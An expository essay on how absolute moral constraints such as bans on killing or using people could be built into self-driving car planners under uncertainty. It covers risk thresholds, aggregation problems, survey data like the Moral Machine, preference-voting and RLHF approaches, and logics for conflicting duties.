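A motion planner can only estimate the probability that a path will kill someone. It may estimate a 0.8 per cent chance of killing a cyclist on one path and 0.3 per cent on another. A rule such as "never kill a bystander" doesn't determine whether either path is allowed until somebody decides how likely a death must be for the rule to forbid a path. It may also be unclear whom the rule protects, so the planner may have to estimate people's responsibility for the accident as well as their injuries.

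### What an absolute ban could forbid

The strictest version of the ban forbids any manoeuvre that might kill. This would rule out driving, since every trip carries some risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* gives the example of driving a friend to the airport, which is plainly permissible although the driver could hit a pedestrian. The weakest version forbids only what is certain to kill. But nobody is ever certain of breaking a constraint, as Lee-Stronach points out in *Morality, Uncertainty*, so this version would forbid nothing, not even driving at a crowd with a 99 per cent chance of killing someone.

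A threshold avoids both extremes by forbidding a manoeuvre only if the probability of breaking the constraint reaches some limit, such as 1 per cent. Adler (2007), in *Why De Minimis?*, calls similar cut-offs for negligible risks a widespread feature of American risk regulation. As with thresholds for the number of lives at stake, any exact figure looks arbitrary, because no obvious principle favours 0.1 per cent over 0.2 per cent.

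Designers could instead give lexical priority to reducing the risk of a breach, so that other benefits matter only when paths carry the same risk. This rule always produces an answer, but the answer can be extreme. The car would have to take a three-hour detour to cut the risk from two in a billion to one in a billion, and staying parked would usually rank higher than either route.

The rule can also lead a car to make the wrong choice in a crash. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version that scores an act −1 if it breaks the constraint and 0 otherwise, however many people die. Under this version, a car choosing between a 50 per cent chance of killing one person and a 49 per cent chance of killing five would steer towards the five. Counting each death as a separate breach would prevent this, as it does for ranked rules.

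Thresholds can also fail to guide the choice in an unavoidable accident. If one path has a 90 per cent chance of killing someone and the other has a 40 per cent chance, a 1 per cent threshold forbids both and gives no reason to prefer the second. Lee-Stronach proves that the same problem affects any rule that always gives a verdict, permits some risks and forbids others, and assesses each act independently of the alternatives. Such a rule will sometimes fail to favour the less wrongful of two acts that are otherwise equally good. A planner for unavoidable accidents therefore has to compare paths, even if it also uses a threshold.

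### Two permitted risks that are forbidden together

Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, raised a well-known objection to thresholds. In their example, two skiers are heading down a mountain, and each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people unless you shoot that skier. You believe that you should kill deliberate attackers to save their victims, but must never kill someone who endangers others unknowingly. You cannot tell which kind of person either skier is. If each has an independent probability p of being innocent, the probability that at least one is innocent is

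1 − (1 − p)² = 2p − p²

If p is below the threshold and 2p − p² is above it, you may shoot the first skier and you may shoot the second, but you may not shoot both.

The same thing can happen on the road. Suppose the threshold is 1 per cent and a car makes two manoeuvres, each with an independent 0.8 per cent chance of killing someone. The rule allows either manoeuvre, but the chance that at least one of them kills is

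1 − 0.992² ≈ 1.59%

so it forbids the two together.

A defender of thresholds could reply that the rule applies to each act separately. But if you had only one bullet and could hit both skiers with it, shooting them would be a single act with a risk above the threshold. It is hard to believe that shooting both skiers is permissible with two bullets but wrong with only one.

The number of acts is even less meaningful in a motion planner, because the software keeps replanning and engineers could treat five seconds of driving as one manoeuvre or as fifty. If the five seconds carry a 5 per cent risk of killing someone, spread evenly, each tenth of a second carries only about 0.1 per cent, and a 1 per cent threshold applied to each tenth would let the car continue. Engineers can avoid this by applying the threshold to the whole planned path, but the length of that path depends on how far ahead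 the software plans.

Lee-Stronach shows that the problem remains when thresholds are based on expected harm or on how much the possible outcomes vary. As long as a rule permits some risks, they can add up to one that it forbids. He considers treating one level of description, such as the single manoeuvre, as the correct one, but notes that the choice must not be arbitrary.

### A million trips

Francis and Karhu's point that a remote risk for one car can be close to certain for a fleet also applies to thresholds. Suppose each trip has an independent one-in-a-million chance of killing someone. Over a million trips, the chance of at least one death is

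1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ ≈ 63%, where n = 1,000,000

and the expected number of deaths is one. The total risk passes 1 per cent after about 10,050 trips. A thousand cars making ten trips a day would reach that on the second day.

To keep the risk over the million trips below 1 per cent, the manufacturer would have to reduce the risk of each trip to about one in a hundred million. A larger fleet would need even safer cars, so a threshold for the whole fleet would eventually forbid any fleet that kept growing, however safe each car was. If human drivers would have killed three people over the same million trips, banning the fleet would lead to two more deaths on average. A threshold for each trip avoids this result, but it would let a manufacturer skip a cheap repair that could prevent the expected death.

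### Dignity and insignificant risks

Anyone who drives to a restaurant accepts a small risk of killing someone in return for a pleasant evening, yet Kant's contrast between price and dignity seems to rule out exchanging human lives for convenience. Bjorndahl, London and Zollman (2017), in *Kantian Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, ask how Kantians can respect the difference between persons and things in such decisions. They propose a notion of morally insignificant risk, meant to let people pursue material benefits at some risk to dignity without violating the Kantian's core commitments. They set aside tragic cases in which respect for one person conflicts with respect for another, so their proposal is more relevant to ordinary driving than to the Swerve case.

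The difficulty for such a proposal comes from three claims that are each attractive:

1. No amount of material benefit justifies an almost certain death.
2. A small enough risk of death is permissible for an ordinary material benefit.
3. If someone may take such a risk once, they may take it again on the same terms, however often.

The second claim permits one trip with a small risk p, and the third permits n such trips. The chance of at least one death, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, approaches 1 as n grows. The material benefits of all those trips would then justify an almost certain death, which contradicts the first claim.

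A Kantian must therefore give up at least one of the three. Without the first, a life can be traded for enough of some other good, and without the second, nobody may drive. A Kantian who accepts insignificant risks will probably want to restrict the third, so that many insignificant risks can together become significant. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, lists Bjorndahl, London and Zollman among writers who propose ignoring sufficiently improbable outcomes. This may be reasonable for one driver on one trip, but a manufacturer that ignored a one-in-a-million risk of death on each of a million trips would be ignoring one expected death.

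### Assessing risk person by person

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008) defend thresholds in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith* by asking what each individual is entitled to object to. If this is the basis of the constraint, the threshold should apply to the risk of wronging each person, not to the total risk. You may then shoot both skiers, because the risk of wronging each one is below the threshold. A car may also make both 0.8 per cent manoeuvres if they endanger different people, and a fleet may make its million trips if it spreads the risk widely enough.

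The original problem returns when the same person bears several risks, as Michael Huemer and later Jackson and Smith pointed out. Suppose twenty self-driving taxis pass a woman each day, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of killing her. Her total risk exceeds 1 per cent after about 500 days. To apply the threshold to her, a planner would need a record of the risk every earlier taxi had imposed on her, including taxis from other companies.

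Huemer also objected that the rule favours spreading risk over many people. Suppose a car can take a path with a 1.2 per cent chance of killing one cyclist, or a path with an independent 0.9 per cent chance of killing each of 100 people in a crowd. With a 1 per cent threshold for each person, the car may take only the path towards the crowd. That path has about a 60 per cent chance of killing somebody, and its expected number of deaths is 0.9, compared with 0.012 for the path towards the cyclist.

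Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, gives a more extreme example. If he drives to buy running shoes, his car will release a virus that spreads around the world until it reaches the one person who is not immune at that moment. Each person's risk is about one in seven billion, but somebody will almost certainly die. Tenenbaum thinks he obviously may not drive. Before the trip, nobody faces a large risk, but afterwards a particular victim will have a complaint that Tenenbaum should have anticipated.

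A planner could protect the crowd by minimising total risk as well as limiting each person's share. This would be a sensible design, but it would protect the crowd by adding up risks across people, which the person-by-person approach was meant to avoid.

### Endangering as a separate kind of act

Tenenbaum rejects what he calls the multiplicative model, which most of these proposals assume. On this model, whether an act is right depends on multiplying the values of various possibilities by their probabilities. That makes sense for a theory that aims to maximize some value. But a rule against treating people disrespectfully does not aim to minimize the total amount of disrespect, so it is unclear what multiplying the wrong by its probability would measure.

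In Tenenbaum's view, deontological rules apply to intentional acts, and uncertainty changes which acts are available. A person can usually do something intentionally only if they know they can do it. He imagines driving a truck across farmland where local children often play and are too short for him to see. He may not do this to sell his wheat. During the harvest, a strictly enforced rule keeps the children away, and he would be required to cross if the truck carried food for famine victims. The multiplicative model explains these verdicts by the changing probabilities and benefits. Tenenbaum explains them by applying different rules to killing, endangering someone's life, and imposing a trivial risk. Endangering a life requires a very significant good to justify it, while a small good can justify imposing a trivial risk.

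Whether an act endangers someone does not depend only on how likely it is to harm them. Tenenbaum says he drives badly and shoots even worse, so a friend might be more likely to die getting a lift from him than if he fired a few shots at the friend from ten metres away, but only the shooting counts as endangering the friend.

This allows Tenenbaum to accept that a series of acts can be wrong even if each act would be permissible by itself. He describes an office worker who sometimes brings a dog to work, although one unknown colleague is allergic to dogs. The colleague would be harmed only if they got stuck in a lift with the worker and the dog, which is very unlikely. The worker then becomes the lift operator and takes the dog up and down all day. Each journey is as safe as before, but bringing the dog every day now imposes a significant risk.

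A series of risky acts can also differ morally from a single act with the same total risk, though it does not always. If every loaded shot hits, firing six guns at someone, each with one bullet in six chambers, has a 66.5 per cent chance of hitting them. Firing one gun with four bullets in six chambers has about the same chance, and spreading the risk over six guns makes no moral difference. By contrast, Tenenbaum thinks that establishing a criminal justice system, which will almost certainly convict some innocent people over time, is a different kind of act from punishing one person who is almost certainly innocent.

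Putting a fleet on the road could resemble either example. A company that runs a useful transport service and takes care to reduce its risks is more like the justice system. A company that knows about a one-in-a-million steering fault and keeps selling the cars to avoid the cost of a recall is more like the person with six guns. Both fleets could be expected to cause the same number of deaths. This distinction is useful for judging a company, but it depends on the company's purposes and alternatives, which a car cannot determine during a trip.

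### Limiting how much benefits can count

Some deontologists are more willing to use decision theory. Lazar's *Duty and Doubt* argues that some of decision theory's central tenets should not put deontologists off. One way to represent an absolute constraint with ordinary expected values is to cap the value of everything that competes with it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, saving lives is worth at most 100, however many people are saved, while killing an innocent person counts as −1,000. No number of lives saved can then justify an act that is certain to kill an innocent person, but saving enough people can justify an act with almost a 10 per cent risk of doing so.

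Suppose saving n lives is worth 100(1 − 2⁻ⁿ). Saving one person would be worth 50 and could justify a risk of up to 5 per cent. Saving five would be worth about 97 and could justify up to 9.7 per cent. A planner could easily apply this rule, but the planner's designers would have to explain why saving a fifth person is worth so much less than saving the first.

Lee-Stronach defends such limits by appealing to Kant's claim that a good will is the condition of every other good. If the value of doing good depends on not wronging anyone, a benefit may count for less when it results from a wrong such as killing. It is less clear why saving one person should be worth less because others are saved too.

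The limit also creates a problem for fleets. A trip worth slightly more than 0.001 justifies a one-in-a-million risk of a loss of 1,000. A million such trips carry a 63 per cent chance of at least one death, which is an expected loss of at least 632, but they cannot be worth more than 100 if the limit of 100 covers their combined benefits. The rule therefore permits each trip on its own but forbids the million together. A consistent planner would have to count the benefits the fleet had already produced, and would at some point stop making trips.

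### Which rules a planner could follow

The table applies the numerical rules to the examples above. The third column shows which path the car may take if it has to choose one and the two paths have equal benefits.

| Rule | Two 0.8% risks to different people | 1.2% for one cyclist or 0.9% for each of 100 people | A million trips at one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| No risk of killing | Forbids both | Neither | Forbids every trip |
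| 1% threshold for each manoeuvre or trip | Allows both | Neither | Allows them |
| 1% threshold for the whole series | Allows either, but not both | Neither | Forbids the series |
| 1% threshold for each person | Allows both | Towards the crowd | Allows them if nobody's total reaches 1% |
| Lexical priority for reducing the risk | Allows them only if nothing is safer | Towards the cyclist | Allows them only if nothing is safer |
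| Upper limit on benefits | Depends on the benefits | Towards the cyclist | Allows each trip, but not the series |

A planner could calculate most of these verdicts if it had good estimates, but a threshold can make it behave strangely. If passing closer to a cyclist saves time, an optimiser will tend to choose a path just inside the limit, accepting a risk of 0.999 per cent and rejecting one of 1.001 per cent. Tenenbaum finds it implausible that such a small difference could make a wrong act permissible. He describes someone who cannot shoot an attacker without seriously endangering a bystander, and who aims a millimetre to one side to reduce the risk very slightly. A car's estimates are also unlikely to be accurate enough to distinguish such similar risks.

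Tenenbaum's approach suggests a different rule for ordinary driving. He says that if you don't know whether a dinner guest is vegetarian, you have to find out before you cook. Similarly, a car that cannot detect whether a child is behind a parked van should slow down until it can. But perception software produces probabilities, so engineers still have to set the probability at which the car treats the road as clear. In an unavoidable accident, there may be no time to find out more.

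The most workable design would probably have the car's planner choose each path, and the company and its regulator judge the fleet as a whole. In normal driving, the planner could reject any path that exposes one person to more than a set risk, then choose the remaining path with the lowest total risk. If every path exceeded the limit, it would have to compare how much harm each one risks and to whom. Sven Ove Hansson's principle, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, is better suited to judging the fleet. It permits exposing a person to a risk only as part of a fair social system of risk-taking that benefits them. A pedestrian who never rides in a self-driving car could still benefit if the cars made the streets safer.

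### Whether imposing a risk uses someone

Most risks a car imposes do not use anyone as a means. A pedestrian with a small chance of being hit contributes nothing to the passenger's journey, which would go just as well on an empty street. Imposing the risk may still be wrong for another Kantian reason. Someone who recklessly endangers a person may fail to treat them as an end, even if nobody is hurt. A company that skips brake inspections to save money could wrong pedestrians in this way without using them as a means.

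A company that tests unfinished software on public roads to learn how the car behaves around pedestrians needs those pedestrians to be there, and they have not agreed to take part. On Kleingeld's account, the company uses them merely as means if it would go ahead whether or not they consented. The low risk may make this a less serious wrong, but the company is still using them.

A planner can also rely on a person who may not be there. Suppose a car with failed brakes is heading for five people. One path has a 30 per cent chance of hitting a cyclist, and the impact would slow the car enough to save all five. If the planner removes the cyclist from its simulation, the expected number of deaths among the five rises from 3.5 to 5. A check that rejects any path where this rise exceeds 0.1 would reject this one, but it would allow the same path if the chance of hitting the cyclist were 1 per cent,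 because the rise would be 0.05.

A planner that does not model how hitting a person slows the car needs no such threshold, because the possible presence of a cyclist can never make it rank a path higher. An absolute ban on planning to use people can therefore hold up better under uncertainty than an absolute ban on killing, because it restricts what can count in favor of a path rather than how much risk the path may carry.

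## Learning the rule from human judgements

Designers who do not want to choose a crash rule themselves could try to learn one from the public, either by surveying people and adopting the rule most of them accept or by training the software directly on people's choices. Neither method will produce a constraint unless the questions let people express one and the software can represent it.

### Approving of a car and buying it

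*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six surveys of Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In the first, 76 per cent of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. The second, with 451 participants, varied the number of pedestrians from 1 to 100. Approval of the sacrifice averaged 23 per cent when it would save one pedestrian, and rose with the number saved.

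Threshold deontology and harm minimisation would both predict roughly this pattern. Under threshold deontology, the passenger is protected until enough other lives are at stake. Under harm minimisation, there is no reason to kill one person to save one, since the number of deaths stays the same. The answers also don't show whether respondents object to using people as a means, because a passenger who dies when the car turns away is not a means to saving the pedestrians.

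In the fourth survey, 267 participants divided 100 points among several crash algorithms. They gave many points to a car that would swerve into one pedestrian to save ten, both for its morality and as a car they would buy. A car that would kill its own passenger to save ten received a median of 50 points for morality but only 33 as a purchase. Self-interest explains this gap better than a constraint against killing, since participants readily accepted the death of a bystander.

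The sixth survey asked 393 people about a law requiring self-driving cars to minimise casualties. The median likelihood of buying such a car was 59 out of 100 without the law and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues conclude that the law could lead to more deaths by delaying the adoption of safer cars. This is a practical problem for Gogoll and Müller, who wanted one compulsory setting for everybody.

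In the fifth survey, 376 participants judged a sacrifice about equally moral whether a human driver or a car's software made it, with a median rating of 70. They were more willing to let the law require the sacrifice when software made the decision, but even then average agreement was below the midpoint of the scale. The participants apparently gave little weight to the objection raised against Crisp's view, which is that software, unlike a driver, sacrifices somebody else's life. People might still hold machines to a different standard when the victim is a bystander.

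### What the Moral Machine tested

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) collected 39.61 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. Its website showed visitors a self-driving car with failed brakes and two possible outcomes, and asked what the car should do. The scenarios varied nine factors: the potential victims' species, number, age, sex, fitness and social status, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, whether the car had to swerve to spare them, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

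For each factor, Awad and colleagues calculated how much more often respondents spared characters with one attribute than those with the other, averaging over everything else. The difference for age was 0.49, so respondents spared the younger group in about three quarters of the comparisons. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

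None of the nine factors concerns using someone as a means. In every scenario one group dies and the other lives, and the survivors would have been just as safe if the victims had never been there. Everyone at risk is either in the car or crossing the road, so the answers provide no evidence about protecting a person on the pavement. *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues, 2017) reports a virtual driving study that did include a pavement as a possible safe place. Participants generally spared the larger number, and the other variables had limited influence.

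The factor closest to a constraint is whether the car swerves. Respondents slightly preferred the car to stay on course, but Awad and colleagues consider this preference too weak to matter much for policy. Some respondents could still be following an absolute rule, which the average would not reveal. If 10 per cent of respondents always kept the car in its lane and everyone else ignored the lane, the measured difference would be 0.10. It would also be 0.10 if nobody followed an absolute rule and every respondent chose to stay in the lane 55 per cent of the time.

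Respondents also had to choose one group to save. Hölzer discusses a 2020 study by Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray, in which fewer than 1,000 participants could ask for equal treatment instead. With this option, the share who preferred to save people of high status fell from 79.7 to 12.7 per cent. Paulo and Kirchmair cite the same study as showing that 81.6 per cent still wanted to save the larger number and 17.9 per cent preferred equal treatment. Hölzer checked the supplementary data and thinks Paulo and Kirchmair swapped these two figures.

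If he is right, most participants did not want the car to favour the larger group once they could decline to choose. That would weaken the empirical case for harm minimisation, but it would not show support for staying in the lane. A car that treats both groups equally still has to hit one of them, and it could choose which by tossing a coin.

### Side effects, use and pushing

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, come closer to testing the ban on using people. They added three traditional trolley cases to the Moral Machine website, with a runaway boxcar in place of the trolley. In each, a man in blue could sacrifice one person to save five. About 70,000 people judged what he should do in all three cases. Their Switch case is Thomson's Bystander case.

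| Case | Average share choosing the sacrifice | Does the victim's body stop or slow the boxcar? | Does the man push the victim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 81% | No | No |
| Loop | 72% | Yes | No |
| Footbridge | 51% | Yes | Yes |

Support is 9 percentage points lower in Loop than in Switch, and the main difference between the two cases is that the rescue in Loop depends on the victim's body. Support falls by another 21 points in Footbridge, where the rescue also depends on the victim's body. Most of the resistance to Footbridge therefore seems to come from something else. Pushing is the obvious candidate, which would fit Greene and colleagues' finding that people object less to dropping the man through a trapdoor.

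The 9 points may understate how much people object to using someone. Many people find it hard to decide whether the man in Loop dies as an intended means or a foreseen side effect, and Kleingeld argues that the bystander need not be using him. The wording of the question also matters, because respondents said what the bystander should do, whereas a constraint concerns what an agent is permitted to do. A respondent who thought the bystander could permissibly flip the switch or leave it alone still had to pick one.

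The order of the three cases was the same in all 42 countries. An earlier international project, Many Labs 2, found significantly more support for Switch than for Loop in 11 of 19 countries, and for Loop than for Footbridge in 16. Using someone as a means therefore seems to have a real but small effect on people's judgements. Most respondents were willing to sacrifice the person in Loop, so if Loop is the better guide to the Microcar case, where nobody pushes anyone, a rule learned from these answers would probably permit the collision that Paulo and Kirchmair reject.

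The level of support is less stable than the order. Paulo and Kirchmair cite a 2007 study in which only about 10 per cent found it acceptable to push the man, compared with 51 per cent here. Awad and colleagues point to evidence that such sacrifices have become more acceptable over recent decades, with support of roughly 45 to 60 per cent among people born after 1990. Their respondents were also unusual. Of the roughly 20,000 who described themselves, 75 per cent were men, 75 per cent were under 32 and 73 per cent had been to college. A manufacturer that learned its rule from the public could get a different answer about Footbridge depending on whom it asked and when.

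Reputation may affect the answers too. Support for sacrifice was lower in countries where people find it harder to replace their friends and partners. Awad and colleagues suggest that people there have more to lose by expressing a view that makes them seem untrustworthy, though the same pressure might change what they believe.

### Automating the decision by vote

According to *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022), Awad described the original purpose of the Moral Machine as purely descriptive. But he and two of his colleagues on the project also helped to write a proposal for automating decisions with the same data. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, argue that software can make ethical decisions without agreed principles by combining people's opinions. They used 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people, about 14 each.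 Their method has four steps:

1. Ask each person to choose between pairs of outcomes.
2. Fit a model of each person's preferences.
3. Average the models into one.
4. In a crash, choose the available outcome that the averaged model scores highest.

In the second step, a list of numbers x describes an outcome, and a list of weights βᵢ represents voter i. The voter's score for the outcome is βᵢ · x, the sum of each number multiplied by its weight. The model allows for inconsistent answers by giving the voter a certain probability of preferring outcome x to outcome z:

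P(i prefers x to z) = Φ(βᵢ · (x − z))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. The third step averages the weights:

β̄ = (β₁ + … + β_N) / N

Noothigattu and colleagues prove that, with preferences in this form, the outcome with the highest average score wins or ties for first place under any voting rule that meets some mild conditions, so the car does not have to run an election in an emergency. In 3,000 test cases, the averaged model picked the same winner as an estimated vote of the individual models 98.2 per cent of the time with two outcomes, and 95.1 per cent with ten. These figures measure how well the average represents the modelled voters, not whether the voters chose rightly or whether 14 answers are enough to model each of them well.

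Averaging can also give a voter with a strict rule more than one vote's worth of influence. Suppose two outcomes differ in a single feature. One voter gives that feature a weight of 10, and two others give it −1. The average is about 2.7, so the car chooses the outcome with that feature, although two of the three voters prefer the other outcome. The 98.2 per cent agreement suggests that such reversals were rare in the Moral Machine data.

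The larger problem for constraints is that x does not record whether the car swerves or whether a victim's body saves anyone else, so the model cannot learn a rule against swerving or against using people. It does record whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, how many there are of each of 20 types of character, and the total number. If a voter always kept the car in its lane, the model would have to attribute those answers to the victims' characteristics or treat them as noise.

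Noothigattu and colleagues recognise some of these limits. They question whether gender and profession should affect who lives, and they accept that the data leave out probabilities and degrees of harm. They would use the vote only when neither technical measures nor legal constraints can resolve the dilemma, and they hope to add ethical principles later. A designer could therefore give a constraint lexical priority over the vote, but would have to derive it from a source other than the vote. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) builds on the voting approach and mentions brake failure in a self-driving car as a possible application.

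### Popular preferences and equality

Ava Thomas Wright objects that a popular preference can be wrong, as majorities in the slave-owning American South were. She adds that even a correct majority has no right to have its raw preferences carried out. The authority of majority rule in a democracy depends on respect for freedom and equality, and on safeguards such as representative government and due process, all of which a website poll lacks.

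Her main examples are the Moral Machine preferences for sparing people of higher status, fitter people, women and the young. She thinks a car that acted on them would fail to treat people as moral equals. She does not object in the same way to sparing more lives or to sparing humans over pets, so her argument from equality is not an argument against harm minimisation. She proposes that legitimate public law settle such disputes.

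Supporters of voting could remove status and gender from the model. Bigman and Gray's result gives them another reason, since most people apparently stop favouring high status once they can ask for equal treatment. Age is harder to remove, because the preference for sparing the young was among the strongest in the data. Rule 9 of the German Ethics Commission prohibits distinctions based on personal features such as age. Awad and colleagues warn that policymakers who follow such a rule will have to explain it, and will face a backlash when a car sacrifices children. They do not argue that policymakers must follow public opinion. Awad told Inside Science that "the experts don't have to cater to the public's interest", especially when the experts find the public's preferences problematic.

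Removing features answers only part of Wright's objection. A vote on numbers alone would treat the victims more equally, but the respondents would still have no authority to decide whom a car may kill. The same issue arises when researchers test ethical software against dilemmas, a practice that *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* examines. If the majority's answers are counted as correct, software will score well for sparing an executive over a homeless person.

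### The Ethical Decision Head

Engineers can train a car's software with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method also used for chatbots, instead of counting votes. People compare pairs of behaviours, a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and training adjusts the software to increase the predicted reward. *The Ethical Decision Head* (Mbrice, Ali and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to crashes. When braking is not enough, its system takes over from the ordinary driving software and chooses between staying on course, swerving left and swerving right.

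They wrote 200 scenarios, using 160 for training and 40 for testing. Each scenario was a list of 40 numbers describing details such as the car's speed and the pedestrians in each direction, so the system never drove a car, even in simulation. A rulebook supplied the correct answers. The "utilitarian" answer was the manoeuvre that hit the fewest pedestrians, and the "Kantian" answer was always to stay on course.

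The system learned to give the Kantian answer reliably, but a program that ignored the scenario and always gave the same output would do equally well. Mbrice and colleagues acknowledge this. They treat the condition as a control, which shows that the training process works, and do not claim that the system learned Kantian ethics. The label is also a doubtful interpretation of Kant. Swerving does not necessarily use anyone as a means, and the label would count staying on course as correct even if the next lane were empty.

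For the utilitarian condition, two college-age raters with no training in ethical theory compared pairs of behaviours. The system trained on their feedback never swerved left, and it gave the utilitarian answer in 17 of the 40 test scenarios (42.5 per cent). Swerving left was correct in half of the full set of 200 scenarios, so a program that always swerved left would have scored 50 per cent on that set.

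When Mbrice and colleagues removed the human feedback and rewarded the system directly, accuracy peaked at 90.3 per cent. This figure may not be comparable with the 42.5 per cent, because it is the highest value reached during training and does not correspond to a whole number of the 40 test scenarios.

Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the raters admired self-sacrifice and disliked actively redirecting harm, and that the system faithfully learned these preferences. The evidence for this is weak. Neither preference explains why the system would swerve right but never left, unless the sacrificial option was usually on the right. The utilitarian label counts only pedestrians, so it would often favour sacrificing the passenger, and a preference for self-sacrifice should therefore have raised the score. In the caption to a chart of the rewards, they offer a different explanation, that the reward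 model overfitted to noise in the raters' choices. With two raters, it is hard to tell a shared moral view from personal quirks, and Mbrice and colleagues accept that their finding may not apply to anyone else.

### A penalty for swerving into people

The system also has an optional Kantian penalty, which is closer to a constraint than the label is. Its total reward for an action is

R = 0.3 × R_base + 0.7 × R_learned + λ × R_explicit

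R_base covers basic safety, R_learned comes from the human comparisons, and λ is 1 when the explicit ethical term is on and 0 when it is off. In the Kantian version, that term is −100 if the car swerves and hits at least one pedestrian, and 0 otherwise. The term is off by default, and Mbrice and colleagues report no separate result with it on.

The penalty is meant to stop the car from deliberately using pedestrians as a means, but it depends only on the direction of travel and the number of pedestrians hit. The table shows how it applies to cases from earlier sections, where Thomson's causal test is used to decide whether anyone is a means.

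| Manoeuvre | Is the victim a means to saving others? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve away from five pedestrians into one | No | 100 |
| Stay in the lane and hit the five | No | 0 |
| Swerve into a pedestrian whose body slows the car before it reaches five others | Yes | 100 |
| Stay in the lane and hit a pedestrian whose body slows the car before it reaches five others | Yes | 0 |
| Swerve an occupied microcar into the path of a runaway car | Only if the passenger's weight is needed | 0 |

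The penalty is the same whether or not the car uses the victim as a means. It applies to an ordinary swerve, which uses nobody, but not to a car that continues straight into someone in order to slow down. It also leaves out the Microcar passenger, because it covers only pedestrians. It is a rule against swerving into pedestrians, much like the one Lawlor defends, and its designers would need reasons like his to justify it.

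Mbrice and colleagues limit the learned reward to values between −3 and 3 before multiplying it by 0.7, so human feedback can change the difference between two actions by at most 4.2 points. A penalty of 100 would therefore be a very strict rule against swerving, since no amount of human approval could outweigh it. But the penalty is the same for hitting one pedestrian as for hitting ten, so it gives the car no reason to swerve toward the smaller group if it has to swerve one way or the other.

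Human comparisons alone could not teach the system an absolute ban. The reward model estimates the probability that a rater prefers behaviour A to behaviour B from the difference between their rewards:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R_A − R_B))

If raters reject a manoeuvre 999 times in 1,000, the difference is ln 999, or about 6.9. A manoeuvre they would never accept would need an infinite difference. Training on comparisons therefore produces a soft constraint, and designers who want a hard one have to add it separately.

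Even a soft constraint against using people would require different data. Raters would have to compare pairs of scenarios that have the same number of deaths but differ in whether the victim's body saves the others. The software would also need an input that records this difference. A planner could supply it by simulating the crash with the victim removed.

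## Conflicting duties and what public law decides

In the Swerve case, a hard rule against killing seems to require the car both to leave its lane to avoid killing the five and to stay in it to avoid killing the one. Kant denied that duties can conflict. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (6:224), he argued that a duty makes an act morally necessary, and that two opposite acts cannot both be necessary. He held that only the grounds of duty can conflict, meaning the considerations that would create a duty if nothing stronger opposed them. When they do, the stronger ground prevails and the weaker one creates no duty in that case.

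In *Rightful Machines and Dilemmas*, Ava Thomas Wright gives the example of someone who has promised to meet a friend for lunch and sees a drowning child who would be easy to rescue. The rescue should take priority. On Kant's view, the promise was a ground for going to lunch, but the rescuer breaks no duty by missing it. In the Swerve case it is much harder to say which ground is stronger, and Kant gives no method for measuring them. His claim implies that the designers cannot have both duties, but it doesn't settle which one they have.

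### Logics for conflicting duties

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation. It writes O(p) for "p ought to be done" and ¬ for "not". The standard system agrees with Kant, so it cannot represent a conflict of duties. If p stands for "the car swerves", two lines show why:

1. O(p) → ¬O(¬p) is a theorem of the system.
2. O(p) and O(¬p) together therefore imply both O(¬p) and ¬O(¬p), which is a contradiction.

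In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction. A program that accepted both duties could prove that the car ought to accelerate.

But real laws can conflict by accident. In an example that Wright takes from Navarro and Rodriguez, one traffic law requires drivers to stop at stop signs and another forbids them to stop in front of military bases. Then a local agency puts up a stop sign in front of a base. A driver at the sign will break one of the laws, so it would be odd to say that they cannot conflict. Wright therefore treats a consistent legal system as a demand of justice, which legislators and courts have to meet. She wants a logic that can describe a conflict but still requires somebody to resolve it. Some logics prevent a contradiction from proving every statement by weakening the rules of inference or by letting a statement be both true and false. She rejects them because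 their purpose is to tolerate contradictions.

Non-monotonic logic suits her purpose better. In ordinary logic, a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when more premises are added. A non-monotonic system can withdraw a conclusion when it learns something new. Suppose a car has two rules:

- Rule A: if people are in the lane ahead, leave the lane, unless an exception applies.
- Rule B: if leaving the lane would hit somebody, stay in it, unless an exception applies.

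When the next lane is empty, only Rule A applies, and the program derives that the car must leave its lane. Adding the fact that a motorcyclist is in the next lane makes both rules apply, and the program can then construct two consistent answers. In one, Rule B is an exception to Rule A and the car stays. In the other, Rule A is an exception to Rule B and the car swerves. The program can't choose between them until somebody supplies a preference. If the engineers had written both duties as facts with no exceptions, the contradiction would return.

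Belief revision changes the rules themselves. The best-known theory is AGM, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It has three operations on a set of statements K: expansion adds a statement, contraction removes one, and revision adds a statement while removing whatever contradicts it. A standard definition of revision is

K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

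The program first removes enough of K that ¬p no longer follows, then adds p. If a court rules that drivers must not stop at the sign outside the base, the program removes the rule that drivers must stop at every stop sign. It can keep the weaker rule that they must stop at every other stop sign, because that rule does not contradict the ruling.

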